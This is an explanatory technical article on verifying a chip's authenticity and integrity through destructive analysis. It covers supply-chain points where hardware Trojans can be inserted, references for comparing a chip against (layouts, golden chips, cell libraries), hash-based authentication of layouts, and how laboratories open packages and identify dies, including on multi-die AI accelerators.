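# Destructive analysis of integrated circuits to verify authenticity and integrity

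## What is inside a chip and what a destructive check can ask of it

Destructive analysis of an integrated circuit, or chip, means taking it apart to examine it. A laboratory opens the chip's housing, strips the circuit one layer at a time, photographs each layer under an electron microscope and compares the pictures with whatever the chip should match. Chip makers use much the same techniques to find out why a product failed. In security work, the customer is usually a buyer who wants to know whether a chip is genuine and whether anyone altered its circuit after it left the designer. Because the examination destroys the chip, someone still has to judge what the result means for the chips actually installed in machines.

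### From the package to the transistor

The black rectangle on a circuit board is the package, a housing that protects the circuit and connects it to the board. Most packages are plastic, but some are metal or ceramic. The package contains the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuit. Advanced packages may hold several dies under one metal lid, according to *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 publications on recovering circuits from hardware. Most processors in AI servers come in these multi-die packages.

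The die is itself a stack of layers, with the transistors at the bottom. Transistors are the electrical switches that do the computing, and a modern digital chip has hundreds of thousands to billions of them. Layers of metal wiring lie above them, separated by insulation. A via is a vertical metal connection between two layers, and the word also covers the contacts that connect the lowest wiring to the transistors. The circuit's behaviour depends on which transistors it has and how the wires and vias connect them, so an attacker can change that behaviour by changing either.

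Designers rarely draw transistors one by one. They build digital circuits out of standard cells, ready-made small circuits such as a logic gate, which they place many times over on the die. The cells stand in rows, and where a row has a gap the design software puts in a filler cell, which computes nothing. Filler cells matter here because they are the obvious place to hide something extra. The numbers are large even on small chips. Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), counted 1,467,851 cells in just under one square millimetre of a chip made at the 28 nm process node. (A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology; the length in its name no longer equals any one feature on the chip.)

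### From circuit description to circuit board

A chip's designer writes a specification and then describes the circuit in a special-purpose programming language. Software translates this description into a netlist, the list of the circuit's gates and the connections between them. The available gates depend on the factory. Fraunhofer AISEC's *New study on the synthesis of cryptographic hardware implementations* explains that each manufacturing process comes with a kit that defines its standard cells and design rules. Other software then positions every cell and routes the wires. The result is the layout file, a drawing of every shape on every layer, usually in GDSII format.

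The design company then normally sends the layout file to a foundry, a firm that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, because few design companies can afford an advanced factory. The foundry, or a specialist working for it, turns the layout into masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer. The foundry uses the masks to print the patterns onto wafers, discs of silicon that each hold many copies of the die. The wafers are then sawn into individual dies, which are packaged and tested. An assembly plant mounts the finished chip on a board, and an equipment maker sells the board inside a product, sometimes under another company's brand.

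Attackers can interfere almost anywhere along this path, according to *Analysis of Hardware Manipulations in Distributed Manufacturing Processes*, a study commissioned by Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI). The opportunities for attack in the table come largely from *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023). The last column matters most for planning a check.

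| Stage | What an attacker could do there | Which chips carry the change |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit description and netlist | Add logic by hand, through rigged design software, or inside a circuit block bought from a supplier | Every chip, because the approved design contains it |
| Layout file, in transit or at the foundry | Add, exchange or remove cells and wires | Every die from the resulting masks |
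| Masks and wafer processing | Use a second set of masks; change the chemical treatment of existing transistors | The dies from those masks or wafers |
| Packaging and assembly | Add hardware, such as an antenna, inside the package | The parts that passed through those hands |
| Equipment maker, distribution, transport | Exchange a good part for another one | Individual parts |

### Hardware Trojans

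A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit. Sisejkovic and colleagues add that it must be intentional and stealthy, since the same change made by accident would be an ordinary fault. They describe a trigger, which detects an event such as a rare input, a counter reaching a certain value or a radio signal, and a payload, which then does the damage. One of their examples is in the part of a processor that decodes instructions. The chip works normally until the trigger detects a particular sequence of instructions, and then the processor stops executing anything.

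*SCARF* (2024), a paper on defending chips against the foundry, classifies Trojans by whether they add, substitute or remove circuitry in the layout. Added logic is often placed where the design has filler cells, and its vias stand out under the microscope because there should be none there. A gate swapped for another of the same width is much harder to spot.

Nobody knows how often hardware Trojans are inserted into chips. Sisejkovic and colleagues knew of no confirmed case outside the laboratory as of January 2023, but they doubt that a company would announce an infected chip if it found one, so the lack of reports is weak evidence either way. The best-known suspected case, a Syrian radar system that failed to warn of an airstrike, remains unconfirmed. The concern is based on demonstrations in which researchers have had working Trojans manufactured in silicon and have inserted them into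 designs automatically with standard design software. Counterfeit chips are a far more common problem, with established inspection standards.

### Three questions of rising difficulty

A buyer who asks a laboratory to "verify" a chip could mean three quite different things, and they differ enormously in cost.

Checking whether a part is what the seller says it is starts with the outside of the chip. Someone may have sanded off the old markings and printed new ones, or pulled the chip from a scrapped board and sold it as new. SAE International's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by External Visual Inspection* covers tests for remarking and resurfacing, measurement of the part's dimensions and inspection of its surface texture. It belongs to a family of standards for electrical, electronic and electromechanical (EEE) components.

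A convincing package can hold the wrong die, such as an older version of the chip or another maker's product, so the laboratory has to open the package to check. SAE International's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Delid/Decapsulation Physical Analysis Test Methods* (2016), from the same family of standards, sets out how to remove the lid or the plastic and examine the internal structure. This check is still fairly simple. In the process that Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) describe in *CRESS*, a photograph of the whole die is one of the first results, well before anyone removes a layer of the circuit.

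Checking that die against its design everywhere takes orders of magnitude more work, because the check must cover each of a million or more cells and all the wiring above them. A general view of the die is useless for this because it looks the same after a gate has been exchanged. SAE International's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Design Recovery Test Methods* (2016) describes removing the layers, imaging them, and either comparing the images or recovering the design from them. The standard's stated purpose is to judge whether a part is authentic, but the same images can be used to search for alterations.

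Authenticity means that the part and the die inside it are what the seller claims and come from the maker the seller names. Integrity means that the circuit on the die matches the approved design, with nothing added, missing or replaced. Neither guarantees the other. If a rogue engineer at the genuine foundry alters a layout, the resulting chips have the right maker, markings and general appearance but lack integrity. A chip can also have integrity without being authentic. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) describes foundries that make more chips than the designer ordered and sell the surplus. Such a chip has the original's specification but may not have gone through the same testing. If it was made with the same masks, comparing its layers with the layout will find nothing wrong. A contract for an analysis should therefore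 state which property the laboratory is to examine.

### Altered masks, swapped parts and flawed designs

If an attacker changes the layout file before the foundry makes the masks, every die made from those masks will carry the change, so an examiner can use any of them as evidence. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that one person with access to the files could exchange a standard cell for another from the same library, and that the foundry's normal process would carry the change into silicon without anybody else noticing.

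In substitution, by contrast, the attacker slips different parts into the supply without interfering with the factory, so good and bad parts travel together. *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits* (Areno, 2020), an Intel white paper, describes components that look and work like the real ones but have a hidden extra function. Someone with physical access could swap some components fairly quickly, even after the product has left the production line. Taking apart one good chip gives no information about another in the same tray if the other came from somewhere else.

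One case falls between the two. In *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022) imagine a foundry that produces a batch of at least a hundred chips for bank login cards and makes a few of them with a second mask containing a Trojan. The extra mask costs money, but the attacker may think a bank is worth it. Although the Trojan is in a mask, the buyer faces the same problem as with a substitution. Most of the batch is clean, so a few clean samples do not clear the rest, and the number of chips the buyer would need to destroy is a sampling question.

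Substitution can also occur elsewhere on the board and leave the chip itself untouched. For the BSI study, engineers hid additional chips under coils and capacitors on a laptop's main board. idw's *Threat from Hardware Trojans* (2024) reports that the extra chips were barely noticeable under a microscope or even on X-ray images. A destructive check of the laptop's processor would have correctly found no fault, but it would not have revealed the added chips.

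Comparing a chip with its layout file cannot reveal a malicious function that was already in the approved design, because the chip and the file both contain it and therefore match. Research on image comparison generally excludes this case. Both Puschner and colleagues and Dorschel and colleagues assume that the finished design is benign and look only for changes made afterwards.

That is a reasonable way to define a research problem, but it leaves out what may be the easiest attack, which is altering the design before it reaches the foundry. Sisejkovic and colleagues score each opportunity for attack by impact and by effort, meaning how hard the design is to understand in the form available to the attacker. Effort runs from 1 for a circuit description through 3 for a layout to 5 for a finished device, and is halved if the attacker works outside the designer's control. An outside design house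 that receives the circuit description scores 0.5, and a foundry employee working from the layout scores 1.5. Both receive the highest impact score, 4. The scores are judgements rather than measurements, and they rate swapping in an infected device as the hardest route, at 2.5, which fits badly with Areno's quick exchange. Effort here means the work of tailoring a Trojan to the design, which a crude counterfeit does not need. Still, it is hard to dispute that the design house has the easier task, since readable text is easier to alter sensibly than a drawing of polygons. Assurance about the design has to come mainly from examining the netlist and the layout data before manufacture.

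### Why the laboratory takes the chip apart

The laboratory first opens the package and takes out the die. It then removes the die's layers one at a time (delayering) and images each with a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which builds up a picture by moving an electron beam over the surface point by point. Each image covers only a small patch, so software joins many of them into a picture of the layer. A single picture of a 65 nm chip in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* consists of 4,225 microscope images. Finally, the laboratory compares the results with a reference, which may be the layout file, a trusted chip or a library of cells. Some analyses take fewer steps. Puschner and colleagues removed silicon from the back of the die, the side opposite the wiring, and imaged the cells from there. This is enough to check the cells but leaves the upper wiring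 unexamined.

The check destroys the chip because the microscope images only the surface. The chip's features are nanometres across and stacked in layers, so each layer must be removed before the next can be imaged. Dorschel and colleagues consider X-ray tomography and infrared imaging as non-destructive alternatives, and find that so far these either need a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, as their source or cannot resolve enough detail.

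Electrical testing leaves the chip intact and is cheap enough to use on every unit, but a Trojan's designer will have planned for it. Suppose the trigger is one particular 64-bit number. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ candidates, and a tester trying a billion per second would need more than 580 years to try them all. Areno calls exhaustive testing statistically impossible in most cases, and adds that an attacker at the testing stage could falsify the results.

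Physical measurements on a running chip can catch a Trojan that has not yet been triggered, because extra circuitry draws extra current. Ashok and colleagues mapped the magnetic field above a programmable chip and could detect Trojans whose trigger took up as little as 0.5% of the logic. On a circuit of a million cells, that would be 5,000 cells. Puschner and colleagues set out to find 40 altered cells among 3.4 million, each one a separate change. For changes this small, electron microscope images are currently the most practical evidence, and laboratories accept destroying a few chips to get them.

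## Choosing what to compare the chip with

A laboratory will miss any alteration that its reference cannot expose, no matter how sharp the microscope images are. There are five kinds of reference, and most buyers can get only the weaker ones.

### From the full layout to a bare cell library

The full layout file is the strongest reference because it predates the chip and lets an analyst check every cell, wire and via. The designer and the foundry both hold it. *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains from the blockchain research group Flashbots, adds that anyone with both the layout and the foundry's process kit can check that the layout follows from the original circuit description, which people can read and audit.

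A reduced layout is a copy that keeps little more than the name, outline and position of each cell. Puschner, Moos and colleagues released files of this kind, with anonymised names, in *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*. Where the file has a filler cell, the analyst looks for vias that should not be there. Where it has many cells of the same name, the analyst checks that they look alike. Since the file contains no drawing of any cell, the analyst has to use one cell of each type as the pattern for the rest, and a type that occurs only once has nothing to be compared with. If someone at the foundry changed a cell's design in the library, every cell of that type would carry the change, and the comparison would not reveal it. The file also omits the wiring between the cells, so the wiring goes unchecked.

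The third possibility is a trusted chip, which engineers call a golden chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) defines it as a chip that works as its specification requires and contains no malicious modification. The laboratory strips both chips and compares the images layer by layer, including the wiring, so it needs no design data. Trusting the golden chip is hard to justify. Electrical tests are not enough, because a chip with a dormant Trojan passes them. A chip from an earlier delivery may come from the same masks as the suspect one and share its defects. Probably the best reason to trust a golden chip is that somebody has already matched a chip from the same masks as the golden chip to the layout file. Flashbots suggests that once a few sets of images are proven to match the layout, analysts can use them to check later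 chips.

A buyer who has nothing but chips can compare them with one another. This can reveal a substituted die in a mixed delivery, because it will look different from the others, but not an altered layout file, because all the chips share the change. Buying samples at different times and from different sellers improves the odds of finding a problem, although such samples are also more likely to differ for innocent reasons. If two chips differ, the buyer still does not know which one is genuine, and trusting the majority among three may give the wrong answer if most of the delivery is bad. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which considers how states could check one another's AI hardware, treats comparison with known devices as only an approximate way to verify a chip's specifications.

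The weakest reference is a cell library alone, a catalogue of what each standard cell looks like. The foundry or a licensor holds it, but an analyst can often rebuild one. Karadağ and colleagues cite both manual extraction from the images and software that finds recurring patterns. With a library, the analyst can identify the gates on the die and notice cells of unknown type. But if the library was built from the suspect chip and includes the attacker's cells, those cells won't stand out. The library also doesn't show whether a particular gate is the one the designer intended or where its output should go. To learn that, the analyst has to trace the wiring and recover the circuit.

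| Reference | Who usually holds it | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full layout file | Designer and foundry | Any added, missing or changed shape that the images resolve | Malicious functions in the approved design |
| Reduced layout | Anyone to whom the designer may release it | Working cells in place of fillers; cells unlike others of the same name | Changed wiring; a change shared by every cell of one type |
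| Trusted chip | Anyone with a chip of well-documented history | Differences on any layer | Alterations that the trusted chip shares |
| Several chips compared | Any buyer | Different dies within one delivery | Alterations present in all of them |
| Cell library alone | Foundry or licensor, or an analyst who rebuilds it | Which gates the die contains; cells of unknown type | Whether the gates and their connections are the intended ones |

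The order reflects how directly each reference shows what the designer intended. If coverage were the only criterion, a trusted chip would rank above a reduced layout, because the chip includes the wiring. A laboratory should use both if it can get them.

### Why a die never looks exactly like its layout file

Even an honest manufacturer produces dies that differ from the designer's layout, so an analyst who does not expect these differences will raise many false alarms.

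The largest difference comes from polishing. The factory polishes the wafer flat many times during manufacture. Where the pattern is sparse, the pad presses harder on the few raised features and wears them away faster. Shauly and Rosenthal (2021), in *Coverage Layout Design Rules and Insertion Utilities for CMP-Related Processes*, explain that factories therefore set limits on how much of each small area the pattern may cover. Software brings sparse areas up to the minimum by adding fill shapes, pieces of metal or silicon that do no computing. (They are separate from the filler cells in the rows of standard cells.)

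The GF180MCU PDK's *13.3 Design rules for Dummy Metal addition*, part of an open process kit for 180 nm chips, prescribes metal squares 2.0 µm wide and 1.2 µm apart where metal covers less than 30% of the die. At that spacing, filling an empty square millimetre takes nearly 100,000 squares on each wiring layer. If the file the analyst compares the chip with lacks these squares, each one looks like an addition to the design.

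Published rules let the analyst predict roughly where the fill will be, but not every factory uses a regular grid. Shauly and Rosenthal describe a method from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, that randomises the shapes so that the fill has no repeating pattern. They also report that leading manufacturers introduced a more elaborate fill at 28 nm. In this fill, each unit on the transistor layer has the pattern of a real transistor but no contacts. An analyst looking for a Trojan among these units has to check for contacts, because the outline alone does not distinguish a dummy from a working transistor.

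Manufacturers also remove metal by cutting slots in wide copper wires when they prepare the masks, because these wires wear unevenly under the polishing pad. Shauly and Rosenthal typically count a wire as wide above 10 µm.

The factory prints the pattern with light, which diffracts at the edges of the mask, so narrow lines come out at the wrong width and square corners come out round. To compensate, the factory distorts the shapes on the mask beforehand, a step called optical proximity correction. *Efficient Model-Based Dummy-Fill OPC Correction Flow for Deep Sub-Micron Technology Nodes* (Hamouda and Salama, 2014) reports that even fill shapes need aggressive correction as the technology shrinks. Because the correction is meant to bring the printed shape closer to the drawn one, the die looks more like the uncorrected drawing, with rounded corners, than like the mask. Comparison software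 has to tolerate small differences in outline, and an attacker can hide small changes within that tolerance.

Revisions cause a different kind of mismatch. A maker who finds a fault after the first wafers will often correct it by rewiring only one or two layers, since a complete new set of masks is expensive. The fill may change as well. Shauly and Rosenthal describe a TSMC tool that removes fill from a wire's new path and adds fill where the wire used to run. A chip that matches its file on every layer but one could therefore contain a Trojan or be a later revision than the one in the file.

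The analyst should ask for the layout data of the exact mask revision used to make the sample chips, with fill and slots added but before optical correction. The designer may not have this version. If the foundry adds the fill, the designer's file lacks it and usually lacks the slots too, because they are normally added after the fill. Some licensors also give the designer only the outline of a circuit block and leave the foundry to insert the contents.

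Asking the foundry for its version of the layout is awkward when the foundry is a suspect. An analyst can handle this by using software to compare the foundry's file with the designer's. The only differences should be fill, slots and the contents of known licensed blocks. Fill may legitimately connect to a power or ground line, but a fill shape that touches a signal wire needs an explanation, as does any extra cell.

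### Why the buyer has no layout

A data center operator who buys accelerators or network switches normally receives no layout, and the chip's designer could not simply hand it over, because ownership is divided. The designer owns the circuit description and the netlist, except for the parts it licenses from others. Flashbots gives memory controllers and clock circuits as examples of parts that designers often license at considerable cost from companies such as Cadence, Synopsys or Rambus, and are not allowed to publish. The foundry owns the process kit, which can reveal how its manufacturing works. Its confidentiality agreements cover any layout file made with the kit, so even a designer who licensed no parts would need the foundry's consent to share the layout.

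Karadağ and colleagues name export rules, licence terms and confidentiality agreements as the main legal obstacles to sharing data in the field. They conclude that researchers can lawfully publish chip images with the matching design data only when both the design and the process kit are open.

The higher assurance levels of Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating secure products, also require developers to keep their designs confidential. This secrecy slows attackers down, but it also means that buyers of certified hardware often have less to check it against than buyers of hobbyist electronics.

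An operator is in an even weaker position than the designer's direct customers because it often buys complete machines from an equipment maker. The equipment maker bought the chips from the designer, and the designer has the contract with the foundry. Any right to have a chip compared with its layout has to pass down that chain, and the operator should negotiate it before the purchase, while it still has some leverage.

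### Getting a comparison without holding the layout

The simplest arrangement is for the designer to do the analysis. It has the file, knows the revisions and can explain odd features that would take an outsider weeks to work out. It also has an interest in catching a foundry that alters its chips. But the operator has to believe the designer's report, and a designer who finds a Trojan in a product already on sale has reasons to keep quiet. Karadağ and colleagues observe that even government agencies must take their contractors' results on trust, because the tools and data are proprietary. The operator can at least choose which chips to test from its own stock, rather than leave that choice to the designer.

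This arrangement is no use if the operator also distrusts the designer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that a verifier who distrusts the designer must also establish that the claimed design contains no backdoor, which a layout comparison cannot do.

A neutral laboratory could receive the layout under a confidentiality agreement and tell the buyer only the outcome. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that neutral verification authorities and privacy-preserving data sharing could help overcome the industry's secrecy. According to Flashbots, such verifiers would have to confirm that they hold a process kit and a layout, that the public netlist and the kit together produce that layout, and that they hold images of a chip which match the layout under a published comparison algorithm.

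In Flashbots' scheme the foundry chooses the verifiers, which limits how far anyone else can trust them. Flashbots expects one honest verifier to be enough, but that holds only if every verifier must agree to a statement. Flashbots also fears that a foundry that keeps its layouts secret will object to the publication of images that provably resemble them, and might refuse to work with design teams that take part. This is a serious objection to a public scheme, but it matters less to an operator who needs only a private answer about its own chips.

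Nothing in a picture of a die proves which chip it came from, so a dishonest verifier could frame a manufacturer or pass off images of a good chip as those of a bad one. The buyer should record the serial numbers and have a witness present when the laboratory opens the packages.

Cryptography might one day reduce the need for trusted verifiers. With a succinct proof, the holder of a secret layout could show that it had run the comparison correctly without disclosing the layout. Flashbots considers this a much stronger guarantee than a committee, but the computing overhead is high and nobody yet knows whether such proofs are feasible for real comparison algorithms. *BlindMarket* (2026) describes a related method that lets the seller and buyer of a circuit block verify it without revealing their secrets to each other or to a third party. This method applies to designs before manufacture and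 does not compare images.

A reduced layout discloses much less than the full file, and the buyer can then give it to a laboratory of its choice. The foundry may still have to approve the release, because the dimensions of its cells remain visible. The buyer also has to trust whoever reduced the layout, since a renamed or missing cell will distort the comparison.

Anyone can have a chip with an open design checked, but open designs are limited to old processes. The most advanced open process kit that Flashbots lists is SkyWater's at 130 nm. By the essay's estimate, moving the same chip between 28 nm and 130 nm can change its cost by a factor of 20 and its power or speed by a factor of 5 to 10. That difference rules out AI accelerators, but it might be acceptable for a small controller that guards a machine's encryption keys, which attackers have a strong motive to alter.

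Some designers open as much as the foundry allows. *Baochip-1x*, from bunnie studios, presents a mostly open security chip made in a 22 nm TSMC process. According to Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x*, everything on the chip that can compute on data is available for inspection, and its designer argues that waiting for fully open process kits would take too long. A buyer can audit the circuit description, which almost no other commercial chip allows, but the closed process kit prevents publication of the layout. For such cases, Flashbots mentions calculating from the public netlist how many transistors each region of the die should contain, and looking for regions with too many. This could expose a large addition, but methods for proving tight limits do not exist yet, and swapping one gate for another would barely change the count.

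### How to authenticate the reference

All of these arrangements assume that the file the analyst receives is the one the designer approved. Suppose a foundry employee adds a Trojan to the layout, and the laboratory later requests the file from the same foundry. The foundry sends the altered version, the chip matches it, and the laboratory reports no tampering.

The opposite error is also possible. If someone changes only the analyst's copy, a good chip will appear to contain a Trojan and an honest factory will get the blame. A mismatch alone therefore does not show whether the chip or the analyst's copy is wrong. In their experiment, Puschner and colleagues deliberately altered the layout files and left the manufactured chips alone, which produces the same kind of mismatch and is much cheaper than making altered chips.

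A cryptographic hash makes it possible to detect later changes to the layout file. It is a short string of characters computed from the file's contents, and in practice nobody can produce a different file with the same hash. The designer computes the hash when it approves the layout, signs and dates the hash, and gives it to the buyer before manufacture begins. The hash does not reveal the layout, so even a buyer with no right to see the file can hold the hash. The laboratory later computes the hash of the file it has received and checks it against the buyer's copy.

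The designer should compute the hash immediately after checking the layout against the netlist. If the foundry computes it on receipt instead, the hash won't reveal changes made in transit, because it will be computed from the changed file. If a rogue engineer altered the layout before the designer computed the hash, the hash will still match, and the Trojan will be in both the file and the chip.

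Each version of the file needs its own signed hash, because changing a single character produces a completely different hash. The designer's hash therefore cannot authenticate the foundry's version with fill, a later revision or a reduced copy. Each of these also needs a record of how it was made from the version before. For a reduced copy, somebody with access to the full file has to confirm that the stripping program ran correctly and removed only what it should.

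*Silicon Provenance*, an article from the semiconductor industry association SEMI, describes signatures and hash checks that bind design files, manufacturing data and finished silicon into one chain of trust. The link to the silicon is difficult because software can compute the hash of a file, but there is no equivalent for the shapes on a die. A signed record that a die came from a certain file still depends on trusting the factory. A trusted chip has the same weakness, because trust in it depends on records of who made it, stored it and had access to it.

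When a comparison finds a mismatch, the laboratory should check the hash and the mask revision before accusing anybody and, if possible, obtain a second copy of the layout from a different holder. If the layout file is wrong, any clean result based on it is also void. The images remain usable, so the laboratory can repeat the comparison with the correct file without destroying another chip.

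## Opening the package and identifying the die

Once the parties have agreed on a reference, the laboratory records everything it can learn from the intact chip before opening the package. Opening the package removes its markings and usually leaves the chip unusable.

### What to record while the chip still works

It is best to start identifying the chip while it is still in its machine, where it has power and software can read its electronic identifiers. Many processors carry a serial number in fuses, tiny links on the die that the factory permanently burns during testing. The number often encodes the die's wafer and position on it, so a maker with good records can work out when it made the die and who bought the chip. Other fuses switch off faulty parts of the circuit or set the product's grade.

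A counterfeiter can copy a serial number into another chip. Some AI accelerators (processors built for AI work) and server processors offer better evidence because the die holds a secret key, which it can use to sign a random number sent by the examiner. If the maker confirms the signature, the chip almost certainly holds a key that the maker issued. The chip could still contain a Trojan, because a die altered at the foundry would receive its key in the usual way. A die can't sign anything once it has been dismantled. An analyst might still read the serial number from microscope images of the burned fuses, but would have to know where the fuses are and how the maker encoded the number.

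Electrical tests also need a working chip. SAE International's *AS6171/7 Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Electrical Test Methods* offers several levels of testing for the buyer to choose from, and adds burn-in, which means running a part under stress to provoke early failures. An operator with no test equipment can at least run the maker's diagnostic software while the chip is still in the server and keep the results. If the chip behaves oddly after a technician unsolders it, those results show whether it did so before.

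The examiner next inspects the outside of the package and its markings, which usually include the part number, a lot code and a date code for the week of manufacture. *Destructive Physical Analysis (DPA) of Electronic Components* (Lilani, Devaney and colleagues, 2025), a primer on the US military standard for such examinations, describes photographing the markings and checking the part against its datasheet or drawing. SAE International's *AS6171/2A Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by External Visual Inspection* (2017) includes weighing the part. X-ray fluorescence identifies the elements on a surface, so it can show that a marking is wrong before the package is opened. Lilani and colleagues show connectors that were marked as having a nickel finish but had a cadmium one.

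Laboratories X-ray a part before opening it to learn how it is built and where to cut a cross-section. In a package with several dies, the solder joints under each die show its position. Comparing the X-ray images of all the samples shows whether any differs inside. The laboratory should examine such a sample separately, because opening it destroys the arrangement that made it suspicious. Acoustic microscopy sends ultrasound through a part submerged in liquid to find cracks, voids and places where the plastic has separated from the structures inside.

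If a package has a sealed hollow interior, the gas inside is also evidence, and the laboratory must sample it before removing the lid. It punctures the package and feeds the gas into a mass spectrometer. In one example from Lilani and colleagues, one of three samples from the same lot contained about 19% oxygen, a sign that air had leaked in, while the other two held almost pure nitrogen. AI accelerators rarely come in such packages, but specialised parts for aircraft and satellites often do.

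### Acid, laser, plasma and milling

In the simplest plastic package, the die lies with its circuit facing up, and thin bond wires connect its edges to the metal leads. Hard plastic surrounds all of it. The operator usually opens the package with acid, typically nitric, sulfuric or a mixture of the two, applying it to a limited area above the die until the plastic dissolves. Lilani and colleagues warn that acid attacks copper wires more readily than gold or aluminium ones. A laboratory that only wants the die can do without the wires, but it needs them to see which connections the assembler made or to test the opened chip. Acid that stays on too long can also corrode the metal pads on the die's surface.

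A laser burns the plastic away without liquid, and the operator can steer it precisely. It will burn the die if it goes too deep, so laboratories commonly stop just above the die and finish with acid or plasma. Plasma is a reactive gas that removes the plastic slowly and does little damage to copper wires. It leaves the glass particles that package makers mix into the plastic, and if the gas contains fluorine, it may also etch the die's protective coating.

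Opening metal packages requires tools. Lilani and colleagues show a cutter like a can opener for cylindrical packages, and Karadağ and colleagues report milling a lid that covers several dies. Some packages have a cover that lifts off. Force can crack or scratch the die, and a cracked die may lose pieces of its circuit before anyone images them. Karadağ and colleagues found no account of opening ceramic packages in the reverse engineering literature, although laboratories that inspect military parts open them routinely.

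The standard for this work is SAE International's *AS6171/4 Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Delid/Decapsulation Physical Analysis* (2016), which the buyer can write into the contract. One appendix covers unacceptable results. A laboratory should practise on a spare chip of the same type, because a mistake means losing a sample.

### Accelerators and switch chips with several dies

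The dies in an AI accelerator lie face down, and hundreds or thousands of small solder bumps connect the wired side of each die to whatever is beneath it. An examiner who removes the metal lid therefore sees only the blank backs of the dies, with their markings hidden underneath. An infrared camera can show the main blocks of the circuit through the silicon, especially after the laboratory has thinned it, but not the individual cells.

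The large compute die usually sits beside several stacks of memory on a silicon base called an interposer, whose fine wiring carries data between them. A larger board of plastic and copper underneath supports the whole assembly. An adhesive called underfill occupies the narrow gaps around the solder bumps and keeps them from cracking when the chip heats up. It also glues each die down across its entire face, so prying at the edge can easily break the die.

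To examine the back of the die, the laboratory can leave the die attached and thin the silicon from above. To reach the wiring first, it has to detach the die, either by grinding away the board and the interposer from below or by dissolving the underfill in hot acid. Grinding must stop within a few micrometres of the die's top metal layer, and acid strong enough to dissolve the underfill can also corrode the copper around the bumps. A large die can curl or crack when it loses its support, so technicians normally glue it to a flat carrier first.

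Established inspection standards were slow to cover packages with face-down or stacked chips. Brusse (2021) reported in *Task Group for Improvements to MIL-STD-1580 DPA for EEE Parts* that procedures for these chips were still on a list of 56 topics for a future revision. A buyer should ask for the laboratory's own procedure and for pictures of a similarly constructed package that it has opened.

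Opening a single package can yield several pieces. The 2019 version of Huawei's Ascend 910 accelerator contains a compute die, an input-output die, four memory stacks and two dummy dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Each memory stack is a pile of memory dies, normally on top of a logic die that controls them. A switch chip may consist of one large switching die, or of a central die surrounded by separate dies for the high-speed connections.

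Each of these dies can come from a different maker and has its own masks and layout file, so the contract should name the dies the laboratory will analyse. The compute die is the obvious choice, but it is the largest and most expensive. If the concern is data theft, the input-output die may be a better first choice because everything that enters or leaves the package passes through it. It is also often smaller and made on an older process. The logic die under each memory stack handles the data in that stack. An interposer normally contains only wiring, which the laboratory can confirm by checking a cross-section for transistors, although one cut samples only a thin slice. Dummy dies provide mechanical balance and should have no working circuit or signal connections. It makes sense to confirm this with an inexpensive check before setting them aside.

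### How to tell which die it is

Designers usually draw a logo, a part number and a year into the top metal layer, and many add small revision marks for the individual masks. Lilani and colleagues photograph all of these marks and check that the samples are alike inside. The revision marks are worth copying out in full, because the analyst can use them to request the right version of the layout file. None of these marks proves who made the die, since a counterfeiter who copies a circuit can copy its logo too.

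Size is harder to fake and takes minutes to measure. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* gives 14.6 × 31.25 mm for the compute die of the original Ascend 910 and 21.32 × 31.22 mm for that of its successor, the 910B. The long sides are almost equal, but the newer die is 46% larger in area. (Saws do not cut every die to exactly the same edge, so differences of a few hundredths of a millimetre mean little.)

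The floor plan, the arrangement of the main blocks on the die, identifies the design more closely. Memory appears as smooth rectangles, and repeated processor cores appear as a regular pattern. The original Ascend die has 32 AI cores in four clusters, while the 910B die appears to have 25. An analyst compares the floor plan with that of a trusted chip, or with published photographs if no trusted chip is available. A match doesn't confirm the revision, because two revisions of one design can have identical floor plans.

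The laboratory identifies the manufacturing process from a cross-section. It cuts through one sample and measures the thickness, material and spacing of its layers under the electron microscope. Hepp and colleagues note that an analyst with a database of known technologies can then identify the specific technology. The cross-section also guides the later removal of the layers.

One measurement is not enough to identify a process. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A but lags 38%* (James, 2026) reports on a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 processor, made by the Chinese foundry SMIC. The chip's finest wires repeat every 32.5 nm, closer together than in Intel's 18A process, but its transistor density is 38% lower than Intel's. Judged by the wires alone, SMIC would look like the more advanced manufacturer. Identification also depends on the laboratory's reference database, because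 a laboratory that has never cut open a chip from a new process can describe what it sees but has nothing to compare it with.

### Which counterfeits the open package exposes

Sellers of counterfeits use several different tricks, and some leave no trace on the die.

| Type | What has happened | What the die reveals | Where better evidence lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remarked | Someone printed a false part number, grade or date on the package | The wrong part number or maker; nothing if both products use the same die | Tests for remarking, fuse settings, electrical tests |
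| Recycled | Someone took a used chip off a board and sold it as new | Usually nothing | Package surface, solder, serial number, usage records |
| Cloned | Someone copied the design and had it made without permission | Different markings, layout or process dimensions | Cross-section, signed response from the chip |
| Out of specification | Someone sold a chip that failed the maker's tests | Usually nothing, occasionally a visible defect | Electrical tests at the limits of temperature and speed |

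Opening the package is most useful for detecting crude substitution, such as a completely different die or no die at all. PJLA's *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), a checklist for assessors of test laboratories, treats such evidence as potentially conclusive on its own, but several weaker signs together may still be inconclusive.

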